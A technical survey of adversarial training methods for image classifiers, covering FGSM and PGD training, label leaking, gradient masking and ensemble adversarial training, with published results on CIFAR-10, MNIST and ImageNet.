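# Adversarial training variants that were later broken

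## How adversarial training works and when a variant counts as broken

Adversarial training makes machine-learning models harder to fool. During training, an algorithm alters each input to cause a mistake, and the model learns from the altered input paired with its correct label. Most of the research concerns image classifiers, which are networks that sort pictures into a fixed set of classes. Researchers usually test them on CIFAR-10, a set of 60,000 small colour photographs in ten classes such as dogs, ships and trucks. The standard form of the method dates from 2017, and its measured robustness has fallen by only a few points under the attacks devised since. Its many variants, which were meant to need less computation or give stronger protection, have held up much less well.

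### Adversarial examples and the perturbation budget

An adversarial example is an input that someone has deliberately changed slightly so that a model gets it wrong. Croce and Hein (2020) give the usual formal definition in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*. For an image x that a classifier correctly assigns to class c, a second image z is an adversarial example if the classifier's highest score at z is for a class other than c, z lies within a distance ε of x, and every pixel value in z is in the permitted range.

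The number ε is the perturbation budget. Distance is usually measured with the ℓ∞ norm, which is the largest change to any single pixel value. The standard budget on CIFAR-10 is 8/255, which means each colour value may rise or fall by at most 8 on the 0-to-255 scale of ordinary image files.

In *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) used a linear model to explain why such small changes matter. The model multiplies each of its n inputs by a weight and adds up the results. If every input shifts by ε in the direction that increases the total, the total rises by εmn, where m is the average absolute size of a weight. Larger images have more inputs, so even with a fixed budget ε, many tiny changes add up to a large one. Goodfellow and his colleagues argued that deep networks behave linearly enough to share this weakness. On MNIST, a set of handwritten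 digits with pixel values between 0 and 1, one of their networks misclassified 89.4% of the digits altered with a budget of 0.25, with an average confidence of 97.6%.

### The two loops of training

Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, wrote adversarial training as a single optimization problem. Let θ stand for the network's weights, S for the set of allowed changes, and L for the loss, a number that is large when the network gives the correct label y a low probability. The problem is then:

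min over θ of E[ max over δ in S of L(θ, x + δ, y) ]

The E is an average over images and their labels. The inner maximization takes one image, holds the weights fixed, and searches for the allowed change δ that raises the loss most, which is the attacker's problem. The outer minimization adjusts the weights to reduce the average of these worst-case losses. If training could bring the inner maximum close to zero for every image, no attack within the budget, including those not yet invented, would fool the network, because any misclassified image would have a high loss.

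For a large network nobody can compute the inner maximum exactly, so training needs an attack to stand in for it. The cheapest is the fast gradient sign method (FGSM), which Goodfellow and colleagues introduced:

x′ = x + ε · sign(∇ₓL(θ, x, y))

∇ₓL is the gradient of the loss with respect to the pixels, or how fast the loss changes as each pixel changes. FGSM keeps only the sign of each entry and moves every pixel by the full ε in that direction. For logistic regression, a linear classifier, this gives the worst allowed change exactly. For a deep network it is an approximation, because the gradient describes the loss only close to x and the loss may curve before the edge of the allowed region.

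Projected gradient descent (PGD) takes many small steps instead:

xᵗ⁺¹ = Π[ xᵗ + α · sign(∇ₓL(θ, xᵗ, y)) ]

Here α is a step size smaller than ε, and Π moves any pixel outside the allowed region back to the nearest edge. Because the attack computes a new gradient at each point, it can follow curvature in the loss that FGSM misses. It usually starts from a random point inside the region.

In one FGSM training step on a CIFAR-10 image, with ε = 8 and a pixel whose value is 100, a forward and backward pass through the network gives the pixel's gradient, and the pixel moves to 108 or 92. A second pass, on the altered image, gives the gradient for the weights, and the optimizer updates them. This takes two gradient computations, while ordinary training takes one. In the recipe of Mądry and colleagues, PGD takes seven steps of size 2. The pixel starts at a random value between 92 and 108, say 97,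 and might move to 99, 101 and 103, then back to 101 because the gradient has changed sign. After the seventh step, an eighth gradient computation is used to update the weights. One epoch over the 50,000 training images therefore takes 400,000 gradient computations instead of 50,000.

Researchers developed faster variants mainly because PGD training takes so much computation. Wong, Rice and Kolter (2020), in *Fast is better than free*, cite a training time of 80 hours for the PGD-trained CIFAR-10 network. Larger networks add to the training time. Mądry and colleagues made their CIFAR-10 network ten times wider to gain robustness, and found that small networks under PGD training could end up assigning every image to the same class.

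The outer loop also depends on an assumption, because updating the weights at the altered image lowers the worst-case loss only if that image is close to the worst case. Mądry and colleagues justify the update with Danskin's theorem, which guarantees that it lowers the worst-case loss for smooth functions and exact maximizers. Neural networks with standard components are not smooth, and PGD finds only approximate maximizers, so the theorem does not strictly apply. Still, Mądry and colleagues found in their experiments that the loss on adversarial examples fell steadily during training.

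Their evidence that PGD is a good enough stand-in was also experimental. For each of several MNIST and CIFAR-10 images, they ran PGD from 100,000 random starting points. The runs ended at many different points, but their final losses were close together, with no extreme outliers. They concluded that an attack using only gradients was unlikely to do much better than PGD, but acknowledged that there might be isolated points with much higher loss that gradient methods rarely find.

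### Why a measured figure is an upper bound

Robust accuracy is the share of test images that a model still classifies correctly under a given attack. A successful attack on an image proves that an adversarial example exists, but a failed attack may have missed one within the budget. The measured figure counts the image as robust whenever the attack fails. It is therefore an upper bound on the accuracy that the best possible attack would leave, and further attacks can lower it but never raise it. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018) point out in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* that a defender has to show that no attack can work, while an attacker needs to show only one that does.

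The CIFAR-10 results that Mądry and colleagues reported for one network show how loose the bound can be. The network classified 87.3% of unaltered test images correctly, but its accuracy was 56.1% under FGSM, 50.0% under seven-step PGD and 45.8% under twenty-step PGD. These are white-box attacks, which use full knowledge of the model, including its weights. Mądry and colleagues also tried transfer attacks, in which the attacker computes the altered images on another model and then applies them to the target. Seven-step PGD examples from an independently trained copy of the network left 64.2% accuracy, and those from a copy with ordinary training left 86.0%, barely below the accuracy on unaltered images. Someone who tested the network only with that last attack would have overestimated its robustness by nearly a factor of two.

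The same looseness exists inside training, where it does more harm. Training minimizes the loss at the point its attack finds, not the true inner maximum. If M is the true worst-case loss and G is the attack's shortfall, training minimizes M − G. This can fall because M falls, which means the network has become more robust, or because G grows, which means the attack has become less effective and the adversarial examples are still there. The training loss looks the same either way, and so does robust accuracy if the evaluation uses the same attack.

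The usual procedure does not directly reward a larger shortfall. As Goodfellow and colleagues noted, the derivative of the sign function is either zero or undefined, so gradient descent cannot account for how an FGSM attack will change when the weights change. But weights that defeat the attack still have a low training loss, so once the optimizer has drifted to them, nothing in training pushes it away. A single-step attack is easier to defeat in this way than a seven-step attack because it computes the gradient at one point instead of seven.

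Gradient masking occurs when a model's gradients no longer lead an attack to adversarial examples that exist. The gradients may have shrunk to nothing, or they may point in unhelpful directions. Athalye and colleagues distinguish gradient masking that a designer builds in, intentionally or not, by adding a component that makes the gradients useless, from masking that the network develops during training. They call the first kind obfuscated gradients. In both cases, an attacker who uses another source of directions, such as the gradients of a second model, may find adversarial examples that the white-box attack missed.

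### The yardstick and three grades of failure

The natural baseline for a variant is the method it was meant to improve. For the PGD-trained CIFAR-10 network, later researchers quote an accuracy under attack of 47.04% at ε = 8/255, slightly above the 45.8% in the original paper. The 47.04% figure appears as an entry dated 10 December 2017 on *cifar10 challenge*, a public page where the Mądry lab invited outsiders to submit transfer attacks while it kept the network's weights secret. Croce and Hein later tested the network with AutoAttack, a fixed set of four attacks that needs no tuning and counts an image as lost if any of the four succeeds. They measured 44.04%. Each of the three gradient-based attacks in the set, run alone, left accuracy between 44.28% and 44.75%.

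A drop of that size is normal. Croce and Hein ran AutoAttack on 49 models without random components, and robust accuracy was lower than originally reported for all but one. The difference exceeded 10 points in 13 cases and 30 points in 8. Calling every lowered figure a break would make the term useless, because it would also cover the baseline. It helps to distinguish three outcomes.

Collapse means robust accuracy falls to zero or close to it, so the defense gives practically no protection within its stated budget. A 2019 method by Mustafa and colleagues, which constrains a network's internal representations, had a reported robust accuracy of 32.32%, but AutoAttack reduced it to 0.28%.

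A variant falls below the baseline when it keeps some real robustness but clearly less than PGD adversarial training gives. Wang and Zhang's bilateral adversarial training (2019), which perturbs labels as well as images, is an example. They reported 58.6% robust accuracy for one model, compared with the 47.04% then on record for PGD training, but AutoAttack reduced the model's accuracy to 29.35%.

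The mildest outcome is a lost advantage, where the network stays about as robust as a PGD-trained one, or somewhat more so, but the claimed improvement shrinks or vanishes. Pang and colleagues (2020) reported 55.0% for a network trained with a replacement for the standard loss, but Croce and Hein measured 43.48%, within a point of the PGD-trained network. In such cases the claim is broken, but the network's robustness has not collapsed.

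The lines between these grades depend on the choice of baseline, and the 2017 network is a modest baseline. On RobustBench, a public leaderboard of defenses tested with AutoAttack, a later PGD-trained network from the Mądry lab's software library scores 49.25%. A variant that scores 47% therefore beats the 2017 network's 44.04% but not the better PGD-trained network. Architecture also matters. The fast-trained network of Wong and colleagues scores 43.21%, slightly below the 2017 network, but it is also much smaller. A comparison with the same architecture and data, where one exists, is a better guide than the 44.04% figure.

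### Whether the baseline still holds

The 2017 network's measured robust accuracy is now stable, so it can serve as a baseline. RobustBench lists each model's AutoAttack score and the lowest robust accuracy that any known attack has produced. For some entries the second figure is several points lower, but for the 2017 network both are 44.04%. The top entry, at 73.71%, is also adversarially trained, with a far larger network and 300 million synthetic images. *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (2026) also lists it as first on CIFAR-10.

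*Adversarial Frontiers* (Scionis, Melis and colleagues, 2026) gives some evidence that networks do not withstand AutoAttack merely because it has become a familiar target. The study assembled larger sets of attacks, which search for the smallest change that fools a model, and ran them on 30 robust networks. For ℓ∞ budgets, the largest set was slightly weaker than AutoAttack at the standard ε, by an average of 0.2 points on the 13 networks held back for testing. On the Mądry lab's later CIFAR-10 network, AutoAttack left 51.0% of a 1,000-image sample correctly classified, and the new set left 51.5%. All of the study's attacks rely on gradients, so it could not have found a weakness that only gradient-free methods expose. *RobustBlack* (2024) covers part of that gap with black-box attacks, which do not see the target's weights. The success rate of the strongest, Square Attack, fell from 79.04%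 to 16.06% against a network with plain Mądry-style adversarial training.

The protection is still narrow. It fails on more than half of the test images for the 2017 network, and it extends only partly beyond the kind of change used in training. When Scionis and colleagues limited the sum of all pixel changes (the ℓ1 norm) instead of the largest one, AutoAttack cut the accuracy of the lab's later network from 51.0% to 4.7%. This is not a break by the standard above, which requires a variant to fail within the budget its authors set. Nobody had claimed that the network was robust to changes limited in this way.

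## Label leaking in single-step adversarial training

Early work on adversarial training used small images such as those in MNIST and CIFAR-10. In *Adversarial Machine Learning at Scale*, Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016) applied the method to ImageNet, which has more than a million photographs in 1,000 classes. They trained a network on images altered by a single-step attack similar to FGSM. It classified these images almost as accurately as unaltered ones, but multi-step attacks defeated it. When they trained on FGSM images instead, the network classified those images more accurately than the original photographs, an effect they called label leaking.

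### The ImageNet experiment

Kurakin and colleagues trained Inception v3, a large image classifier, on 50 machines, each of which processed a minibatch of 32 images before every weight update. In each minibatch, they replaced 16 images with altered versions computed from the network's current weights. An altered image counted 0.3 times as much in the loss as an unaltered one. They drew ε at random for each altered image, between 0 and 16 on the 0-to-255 scale with small values more likely, because networks trained with a single fixed ε became robust only to that ε.

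For their main results they used the least-likely-class attack. Where FGSM moves an image away from its true class, this attack looks up the class to which the network gives the lowest probability, y_LL, and moves the image towards it:

x′ = x − ε · sign(∇ₓL(θ, x, y_LL))

The sign in front of ε is negative because the attack lowers the loss for a wrong target label. For a photograph of a terrier, the target might be "fire engine". The attack takes the target from the network's output, so it never uses the true label.

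On the 50,000 validation images, a network with standard training scored 78.4% without an attack and 29.5% under the least-likely-class attack at ε = 16. Adversarial training raised accuracy under attack to 73.9% and lowered accuracy on unaltered images to 77.6%. A somewhat deeper network scored slightly higher both with and without the attack.

Kurakin and colleagues then tested the network with the iterative version of the same attack, which changes each pixel by 1 per step and takes 20 steps at ε = 16. Accuracy fell to 1.5%, compared with 0.7% for a network with standard training. Even at ε = 2, adversarial training raised accuracy only from 23.3% to 29.1%. Under a multi-step version of FGSM at ε = 16, the adversarially trained network was slightly less accurate than the standard one (23.2% against 25.9%).

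This counts as a collapse by the grades used for other variants, although Kurakin and colleagues had claimed robustness only to single-step attacks and published the iterative results themselves. They also trained on iterative examples without benefit and suggested that much larger models might be necessary.

### Accuracy above the clean figure

Kurakin and colleagues compared two networks, each tested with the single-step attack it was trained on. One attack targeted the least-likely class, and the other was FGSM, which needs the true label.

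| Attack in training and testing | Unaltered images | ε = 2 | ε = 4 | ε = 8 | ε = 16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Least-likely class | 77.3% | 72.8% | 73.1% | 73.4% | 72.0% |
| FGSM | 76.6% | 86.2% | 87.6% | 88.7% | 87.0% |

The FGSM figures cannot be close to the true robust accuracy. An attacker can always leave an image unchanged, so accuracy under the best attack is never higher than accuracy on unaltered images. At ε = 8, the network must have misclassified at least 12.1% of the validation images (about 6,000) in their original form but classified them correctly after the FGSM attack.

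The formal definition of label leaking applies to individual images. An image's label has leaked if and only if the model correctly classifies the image altered by an attack that used the true label, but misclassifies the image altered by a corresponding attack that did not. Both images in this comparison are altered, so labels can leak even when overall accuracy under attack stays below accuracy on unaltered images. The definition is also somewhat broad, because it includes both cases where the network identified the label from the perturbation and cases where the label-free attack was stronger.

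Kurakin and colleagues re-examined the adversarially trained MNIST network from Goodfellow and colleagues' 2014 work and found that it leaked labels too. Label leaking was most common at ε = 0.3, where 79 of the 10,000 test digits met the definition. Nobody had noticed because the attack caused far more errors than the leaks removed. At each of the seven budgets they list, from 0.05 to 0.5, the network made more mistakes on altered digits than on unaltered ones.

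### How a perturbation can carry a label

Kurakin and colleagues believed that a single-step attack based on the true label changes images in such a simple and predictable way that a model can learn to recognize the change. A small linear model shows how this is possible. Suppose each image is a row of four pixels, and the model separates light images from dark ones with the score

s = 3x₁ − x₂ + 3x₃ − x₄ − 440

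A positive score means "light". If all four pixels have the value v, the score is 4v − 440, so the boundary is at v = 110. A light image with every pixel at 112 scores 8, and a dark image with every pixel at 108 scores −8, so the model classifies both correctly.

FGSM with ε = 2 raises the loss on the light image by lowering its score, so it subtracts 2 from the pixels with positive weights and adds 2 to the others. The image becomes (110, 114, 110, 114) and scores −8. For the dark image the attack does the reverse, giving (110, 106, 110, 106) and a score of 8, so the model now gets both images wrong.

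The attack has also marked each image with its true class. Every light image receives the pattern down, up, down, up, and every dark image receives up, down, up, down. The pattern depends only on the weights and the true label. Because these images are uniform, checking whether the first pixel is darker or lighter than the second always reveals the label.

This check can even be more accurate than the model is on unaltered images. For example, a light image with every pixel at 109 scores −4, so the model misclassifies it as dark without any attack. FGSM with the true label changes the image to (107, 111, 107, 111), and the check correctly returns "light". A classifier that relied on the check would therefore meet the definition of label leaking. If the attack instead moves the image towards the model's least likely class, which is "light", the result is (111, 107, 111, 107) and the check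 incorrectly returns "dark".

For label leaking to occur in adversarial training, a single network must both generate perturbations that reveal the label, through its gradients, and use them to classify the examples. A linear model cannot do both, because FGSM finds exactly the allowed perturbation that most increases its loss. Label leaking therefore requires a network whose loss first rises along the gradient direction, then falls before the step is complete.

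The label also enters the gradient of a deep classifier directly. The undated blog post *Label Leaking in Adversarial Training* derives the dependence for the standard loss:

∇ₓL = Σₖ (pₖ − yₖ) ∇ₓzₖ

Here zₖ is the logit for class k (the score before conversion to a probability), pₖ is the predicted probability, and yₖ is 1 for the true class and 0 for the rest. Changing the label changes which logit's gradient the formula subtracts. The blogger also reproduced the effect on CIFAR-10 with a 110-layer network, which scored 92.12% on unaltered images and 94.81% on FGSM images.

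Mądry and colleagues similarly argued that FGSM produces such a restricted set of examples that the network can overfit to them. With large perturbation budgets, their FGSM-trained networks did poorly on unaltered images and had no robustness to PGD. With smaller budgets, the loss was often close enough to linear for FGSM to find nearly the same examples as PGD.

He, Li and colleagues (2023) provided more direct evidence in *Investigating Catastrophic Overfitting in Fast Adversarial Training*. They trained CIFAR-10 networks with FGSM until robustness to multi-step attacks suddenly disappeared. They then gave every image a random label, ran FGSM as if that label were true, and counted how often the network predicted the random label. With ten classes, guessing would match it 10% of the time, and an effective attack should push the rate below that. The rate exceeded 90% for a network trained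 at ε = 16/255 and reached about 40% for one trained at 8/255. Those networks were getting a label from the perturbation, even when that label was wrong.

He and colleagues also traced much of this ability to a small part of the network. In a network trained at 8/255, they removed the one first-layer channel whose output varied most. Accuracy on FGSM images fell from 99.3% to 13.0%, while accuracy on unaltered images changed by 0.4 points. Doing the same to a network that had kept its robustness lowered its FGSM accuracy by 2.6 points. The patterns are also partly interchangeable between images, as in the linear example. According to *Mitigating Catastrophic Overfitting in Fast Adversarial Training via Label Information Elimination*, label information from certain images can be transferred to others and makes the network much more likely to predict the intended class.

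### Does hiding the true label solve the problem?

Kurakin and colleagues recommended avoiding single-step attacks that use the true label. They suggested replacing it with the network's most likely prediction for testing, and aiming at the least likely class or a random one for training. Wang and Zhang (2019), in *Bilateral Adversarial Training*, later targeted the most confusing wrong class and credited this choice, along with random starts, with preventing label leaking.

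The two recommendations produced very different results. When Kurakin and colleagues trained a network on FGSM with predicted labels, it scored 40.0% on ordinary FGSM images at ε = 16, only slightly better than the 36.7% of a network without adversarial training. A network trained on FGSM images targeting a random class scored 72.5%.

The paper's results also suggested that hiding the label during training might not be enough to prevent label leaking. At ε = 8, the network trained on adversarial examples targeting random classes had 76.5% accuracy under ordinary FGSM and 76.4% on unaltered images. The difference is too small to be meaningful, but an attack that strong should have noticeably lowered accuracy.

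Na, Ko and Mukhopadhyay (2017), in *Cascade Adversarial Machine Learning Regularized with a Unified Embedding*, found a clearer case. They trained a 110-layer CIFAR-10 network with the least-likely-class attack, following the ImageNet recipe. It scored 92.3% on unaltered images and 95.2% on FGSM images at ε = 16, although its training attacks never used true labels. It scored 9.2% under a multi-step version of FGSM at ε = 4.

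Na and colleagues concluded that label leaking is a natural result of single-step adversarial training. To explain it, they compared the gradients at an image before and after it was altered. The full FGSM step works well only if the two agree. In a 20-layer network trained the same way, the correlation between these gradients fell quickly and became slightly negative for ε between 1 and 3. Where it is negative, a further step in the original direction tends to lower the loss. The gradients at FGSM images and least-likely-class images stayed similar to each other, which would explain why training on one attack also weakens the other.

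The evidence for this explanation is limited. The negative correlation was small on average and varied widely across the 128 images, and Na and colleagues offered it only as a possible cause. But later measurements fit the explanation. In *Understanding Catastrophic Overfitting in Adversarial Training* (2021), networks that had lost their robustness to multi-step attacks were least accurate at about 20% of the full FGSM step, and their accuracy rose as the step grew longer.

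A falling loss explains why a full-length step does little harm, but it does not by itself explain accuracy above the clean figure. That requires the loss to fall below its starting value on many images the network originally got wrong. Na and colleagues' FGSM test still used true labels, which could provide the information needed to lower the loss on those images. When they tested the same network with the least-likely-class attack at ε = 16, it scored 90.7%, below its accuracy on unaltered images. Most plausibly, curvature in the loss weakens the attack, and the true label in the test raises accuracy above the clean figure. If so, Kurakin and colleagues' advice holds for testing, but avoiding the true label in training does not prevent the effect.

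### Warning signs in an evaluation

Accuracy above the clean figure proves that the test is defective, but a test can also be defective when accuracy is below that figure, as the MNIST network showed. Another warning sign is accuracy that rises with ε. A larger budget includes every change that a smaller one allows, so accuracy under the best possible attack can only stay level or fall. *Gray-box Adversarial Training* (2018) calls this pattern label leaking, a looser use of the term than the original definition. The pattern can appear even when the attack does not use the true label. Under the least-likely-class attack, Na and colleagues' network scored 88.3% at ε = 2 and 90.7% at ε = 16. A rise alone does not show that a label has leaked, since a single long step can overshoot the most harmful point.

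Ranking networks by their accuracy under single-step attacks can favor the less robust one. Na and colleagues trained a second version of their network with added multi-step examples, computed on an adversarially trained network. Compared with the first version, its accuracy under FGSM at ε = 16 was lower (66.7% instead of 95.2%), but its accuracy under multi-step FGSM at ε = 4 was higher (33.4% instead of 9.2%).

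Label leaking does not explain the main ImageNet result. Kurakin and colleagues used the least-likely-class attack both to train the network and to test it, so no true label could have leaked into the images. The network's accuracy was still 73.9% against the one-step attack but 1.5% against the twenty-step attack. *Ensemble Adversarial Training* (Tramèr, Kurakin and colleagues, 2017) attributed this gap to gradient masking.

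## Gradient masking in single-step adversarial training

Tramèr and colleagues explained why Kurakin and colleagues' ImageNet network failed under multi-step attacks. They showed that single-step training can reach a low loss either by making the network robust or by making its loss surface curve so sharply around each image that a single gradient no longer leads to the small changes that would fool the network.

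### Two solutions to one training problem

Single-step training replaces the inner maximization with the output of FGSM:

min over θ of E[ L(θ, x′, y) ]

Here x′ is the FGSM image, which depends on the weights θ through the gradient. Changing the weights can therefore lower the loss by weakening the attack instead of making the network more robust.

For networks flexible enough to fit almost any function, Tramèr and colleagues describe two kinds of global minimum. At the robust kind, no allowed change causes a high loss:

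L(θ, x′, y) ≈ max over δ in S of L(θ, x + δ, y) ≈ 0

At the other kind, which they call degenerate, the loss at the FGSM image is far below the true maximum:

L(θ, x′, y) ≪ max over δ in S of L(θ, x + δ, y)

The training loss can be equally low at both solutions. Tramèr and colleagues compare the degenerate solution to reward hacking, in which a learning system scores well on its formal objective through behavior its designer did not intend.

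This argument shows that degenerate solutions exist, but not that training reaches them. Kurakin and colleagues' network still misclassified 26.6% of test images under its own training attack, so it was not at a global minimum of either kind. Measurements are needed to determine whether training moves networks towards the degenerate kind.

### A one-dimensional example

Suppose the loss along the FGSM direction is 12t(1 − t), where t is the distance travelled, from 0 at the original image to 1 at the full step.

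The slope is 12(1 − 2t), which equals 12 at the original image. A linear approximation there predicts that the loss will rise by 12 over the full step, so FGSM takes the full step. The actual loss at t = 1 is 0, the same as at the start. Halfway, at t = 0.5, the loss is 3. The standard loss is the negative logarithm of the probability given to the true class, so a loss of 3 means a probability of e⁻³, or about 5%. If there are ten classes, the other nine share 95%, and at least one of them must have more than 10%. The network therefore misclassifies the halfway image, although it classifies both ends of the line correctly.

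A multi-step attack succeeds here. With steps of 0.2, it moves to 0.2, 0.4 and 0.6, then back to 0.4 because the slope at 0.6 is negative. The loss is 2.88 at both 0.4 and 0.6.

A robust network might have a loss of 0.1t along the same line. Its worst loss is 0.1, which FGSM finds. Single-step training would record a loss of 0.1 for this network and 0 for the curved one, so it would favor the vulnerable network. Training with the multi-step attack would favor the robust one.

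Real networks can have a loss surface of this shape. Gomes (2022), in *Measuring the False Sense of Security*, plotted the loss of CIFAR-10 networks along the gradient direction. The loss rose slowly in robust networks, but in networks with masked gradients it rose steeply close to the image and then quickly fell.

### Measurements on trained networks

Tramèr and colleagues trained a larger network, Inception ResNet v2, with the same single-step attack and examined it alongside Kurakin and colleagues' Inception v3. They first measured the approximation ratio, the loss reached by the single-step attack as a share of the loss reached by an iterative attack. On 1,000 test images, the ratio for Inception v3 was 19% with standard training and 7% with adversarial training. For Inception ResNet v2, the ratios were 17% and 8%. The iterative attack may not reach the maximum loss, so the true ratios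 could be even lower.

They also compared the directions of single-step and multi-step perturbations by cosine similarity, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for unrelated ones. The average was 0.13 for the standard Inception v3 and 0.02 for the adversarially trained one.

The measurements also rule out near-zero gradients from a flat loss surface as the cause. The average gradient size was 0.17 in the adversarially trained network and 0.10 in the standard one, so the surface near the images had become steeper, as in the example, where the slope at the start is 12.

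The same pattern appeared on MNIST, where Tramèr and colleagues trained five architectures with FGSM, using the network's predicted class instead of the true one to prevent label leaking. The approximation ratio still fell in all five, to 0% in two of them. A network built only of fully connected layers kept the highest ratio, 16%, down from 49%. Tramèr and colleagues attribute this to its nearly linear loss.

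Adversarial training weakened the attack itself. A standard Inception ResNet v2 had an error rate of 19.6% on unaltered images, 38.0% on images with perturbations computed on the standard Inception v3, and 30.8% on images with perturbations computed on the adversarially trained Inception v3. If the adversarially trained network had only overfitted, learning to recognize its own perturbations, they would have harmed the other network as much as those from the standard Inception v3.

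Masking also develops over time. In *Regularizers for Single-step Adversarial Training* (2020), Vivek and Babu trained a CIFAR-10 network with FGSM and compared its FGSM and PGD losses during training. The two losses were close after 4,000 weight updates, but the FGSM loss was far lower after 60,000. In *Single-step Adversarial training with Dropout Scheduling* (2020), they tracked the ratio of the loss on FGSM images to the loss on the originals. On MNIST it dropped below 1 after about 2,000 updates, so from then on the attack was making the training images easier for the network to classify.

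Single-step training does not always cause gradient masking. Gomes trained two CIFAR-10 networks with FGSM at ε = 8/255. The first had 73.0% accuracy under FGSM and 0.0% under AutoAttack. The second had 33.5% and 26.0%, close to a PGD-trained network's 35.0% and 27.5%. The cosine similarity between FGSM and PGD perturbations was 0.07 in the first network and 0.70 in the second. The accuracies are all multiples of half a point, which suggests only about 200 test images, but the gap between the two networks is too wide for the small sample to explain.

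A low cosine suggests masking only when accuracy under the single-step attack is also high. By itself, it shows that one gradient is a poor guide to the worst allowed change to the input. The cosine was also low, at 0.06, for a network with standard training, which PGD defeated completely.

### Two ways around the curvature

If the misleading curvature lies close to the original image, an attacker can move away from the image before computing the gradient. Tramèr and colleagues built a single-step attack on this idea:

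x′ = x + α · sign(random noise)

x″ = x′ + (ε − α) · sign(∇L(θ, x′, y))

The noise comes from a normal distribution, and α is smaller than ε. The attack still needs only one gradient computation. On ImageNet, α was half of ε, and the gradient step used the least-likely-class attack.

With ε = 16, a pixel of value 100 first moves at random to 108 or 92, then moves by another 8 in the direction of the gradient's sign, ending at 116, 100 or 84. If the gradient's signs were unrelated to the random ones, half of the pixels would return to their starting values, leaving much of the allowed perturbation unused. The attack was still far stronger than the original attack.

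| Error rate | No random step | Random step first | Two gradient steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inception v3, standard | 69.6% | 80.0% | 86.3% |
| Inception v3, single-step training | 26.6% | 64.8% | 58.3% |
| Inception ResNet v2, standard | 50.7% | 56.3% | 69.9% |
| Inception ResNet v2, single-step training | 21.4% | 37.5% | 41.6% |

A random step followed by a gradient step caused more errors in the adversarially trained Inception v3 than two gradient steps did. Tramèr and colleagues concluded that the network's gradients near an image were worse than random directions for finding adversarial examples. However, two gradient steps were slightly more effective against the adversarially trained Inception ResNet v2.

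An attacker can also avoid the curvature by taking the gradient from a different network. Perturbations computed on a standard Inception v4 gave the adversarially trained Inception v3 an error rate of 36.3%, compared with 26.6% for the white-box attack. All four of the other networks tested as sources produced higher error than the white-box attack. The difference could be much larger on MNIST, where one FGSM-trained network had 3.7% error under white-box FGSM and 29.3% on FGSM images computed on another network.

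This reverses the normal order, seen in the standard Inception v3, which had 69.6% error under the white-box attack and at most 43.8% under transfer. An attacker who knows a network's weights can always use a transfer attack anyway, so the best white-box attack is at least as strong as any transfer attack. If a transfer attack does better, the white-box attack must have missed adversarial examples. Perturbations transfer because networks trained on the same data tend to share weaknesses. The curvature that hides those weaknesses is specific to the target network, so it does not affect another network's gradient.

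The result also overturned a prediction by Kurakin and colleagues, because the trained network was less robust to single-step attacks than it had seemed. They had found that multi-step attacks transfer poorly, and reasoned that a network robust to single-step attacks should be fairly safe from attackers who cannot see its weights.

An obvious response is to train on the randomized attack. Tramèr and colleagues tried this on MNIST, and after 100 epochs the network classified more than 90% of the randomized examples correctly, but its accuracy under 20-step PGD was 18.0%. Vivek and Babu found a similar weakness in another MNIST network trained this way, which scored 28.8% under 100-step PGD. On CIFAR-10, Sriramanan, Addepalli and colleagues (2020), in *Guided Adversarial Attack for Evaluating and Enhancing Adversarial Defenses*, measured 33.16% under AutoAttack for a network trained on the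 randomized attack, compared with 44.57% for PGD training and 0.00% for plain FGSM training. The random step therefore gave partial protection, and later methods with a different random start came closer to PGD training.

Multi-step training can also leave gradients that mislead an attack, at least outside the budget used in training. In *On Norm-Agnostic Robustness of Adversarial Training*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2019) attacked an MNIST network that had been trained on PGD with a limit on the largest pixel change. Their attacks instead limited the ℓ2 norm, the square root of the summed squared changes. Accuracy was 92.8% under ordinary PGD but 0.0% under an attack that averages gradients over randomly shifted copies of the image. Within the budget used in training, accuracy under the averaging attack was still 91.3%, so the training attack had not badly underestimated the worst case. For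 that reason, Li and colleagues' description of the result as another degenerate minimum does not fit well. They did not see a similar effect on CIFAR-10.

### Ensemble adversarial training

The degenerate solution is available because the same weights determine both the classifier and the attack. Tramèr and colleagues tried to separate the two with ensemble adversarial training, which takes some of the perturbations from pre-trained networks whose weights stay fixed. Changing the weights of the new network cannot weaken these perturbations, so the network can lower its loss on those examples only by classifying them correctly.

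For each batch, the procedure picks a source at random from the fixed networks and the network in training. It computes single-step perturbations on that source, replaces half of the batch with the altered images, and updates the weights of the network in training. One version of Inception v3 used two fixed networks, and another used three. The fixed networks' gradients never change, so a developer can compute them once before training, and each batch then takes less computation on average than in ordinary single-step training. However, training converged more slowly, taking 280 epochs compared with 187 for Kurakin and colleagues' network.

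To test the result, Tramèr and colleagues transferred five kinds of attack from each of three networks not used in training, and from the three combined. The last column gives the error rate under the strongest of these 20 attacks.

| Inception v3 | Unaltered images | White-box single-step attack | Worst transfer attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard training | 22.0% | 69.6% | 51.2% |
| Single-step adversarial training | 22.0% | 26.6% | 40.8% |
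| Ensemble, two fixed networks | 23.6% | 30.0% | 34.0% |
| Ensemble, three fixed networks | 24.2% | 43.3% | 33.4% |

Error under the worst transfer attack was about 7 points lower than with single-step training, but error on unaltered images was about 2 points higher. Adding a third fixed network made almost no difference to error under transfer attacks, so Tramèr and colleagues credited the gain mainly to separating the attack from the classifier, and little of it to the greater variety of perturbations.

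The method also reduced masking. The approximation ratio rose from 7% to 13% with two fixed networks and to 18% with three, almost the level of standard training. Two gradient steps were again a stronger attack than a random step followed by one gradient step. Tramèr and colleagues attributed the higher white-box error to the smaller share of white-box examples in training, but reduced masking may also have contributed, since a single-step attack becomes more effective when the gradients are informative again.

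Informative gradients did not make the network robust to white-box attacks. Tramèr and colleagues reported that its error rates under the iterative and randomized attacks were similar to those of the single-step network. In *Adversarial Logit Pairing*, Kannan, Kurakin and Goodfellow (2018) later reported white-box accuracy on ImageNet of 1.3% for ensemble adversarial training and 1.5% for Kurakin and colleagues' method. On CIFAR-10, Vivek and Babu trained three ensemble versions, whose accuracy under 20-step PGD ranged from 0.85% to 7.11%. The method failed as a white-box defense from the start, but Tramèr and colleagues had claimed only robustness to transfer attacks.

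Both a theorem and experiments supported that narrower claim. The theorem bounds a network's error under a future attack if the network is robust to the fixed networks' attacks and the future attack is not much stronger on average. It gives no guarantee against a much better transfer attack.

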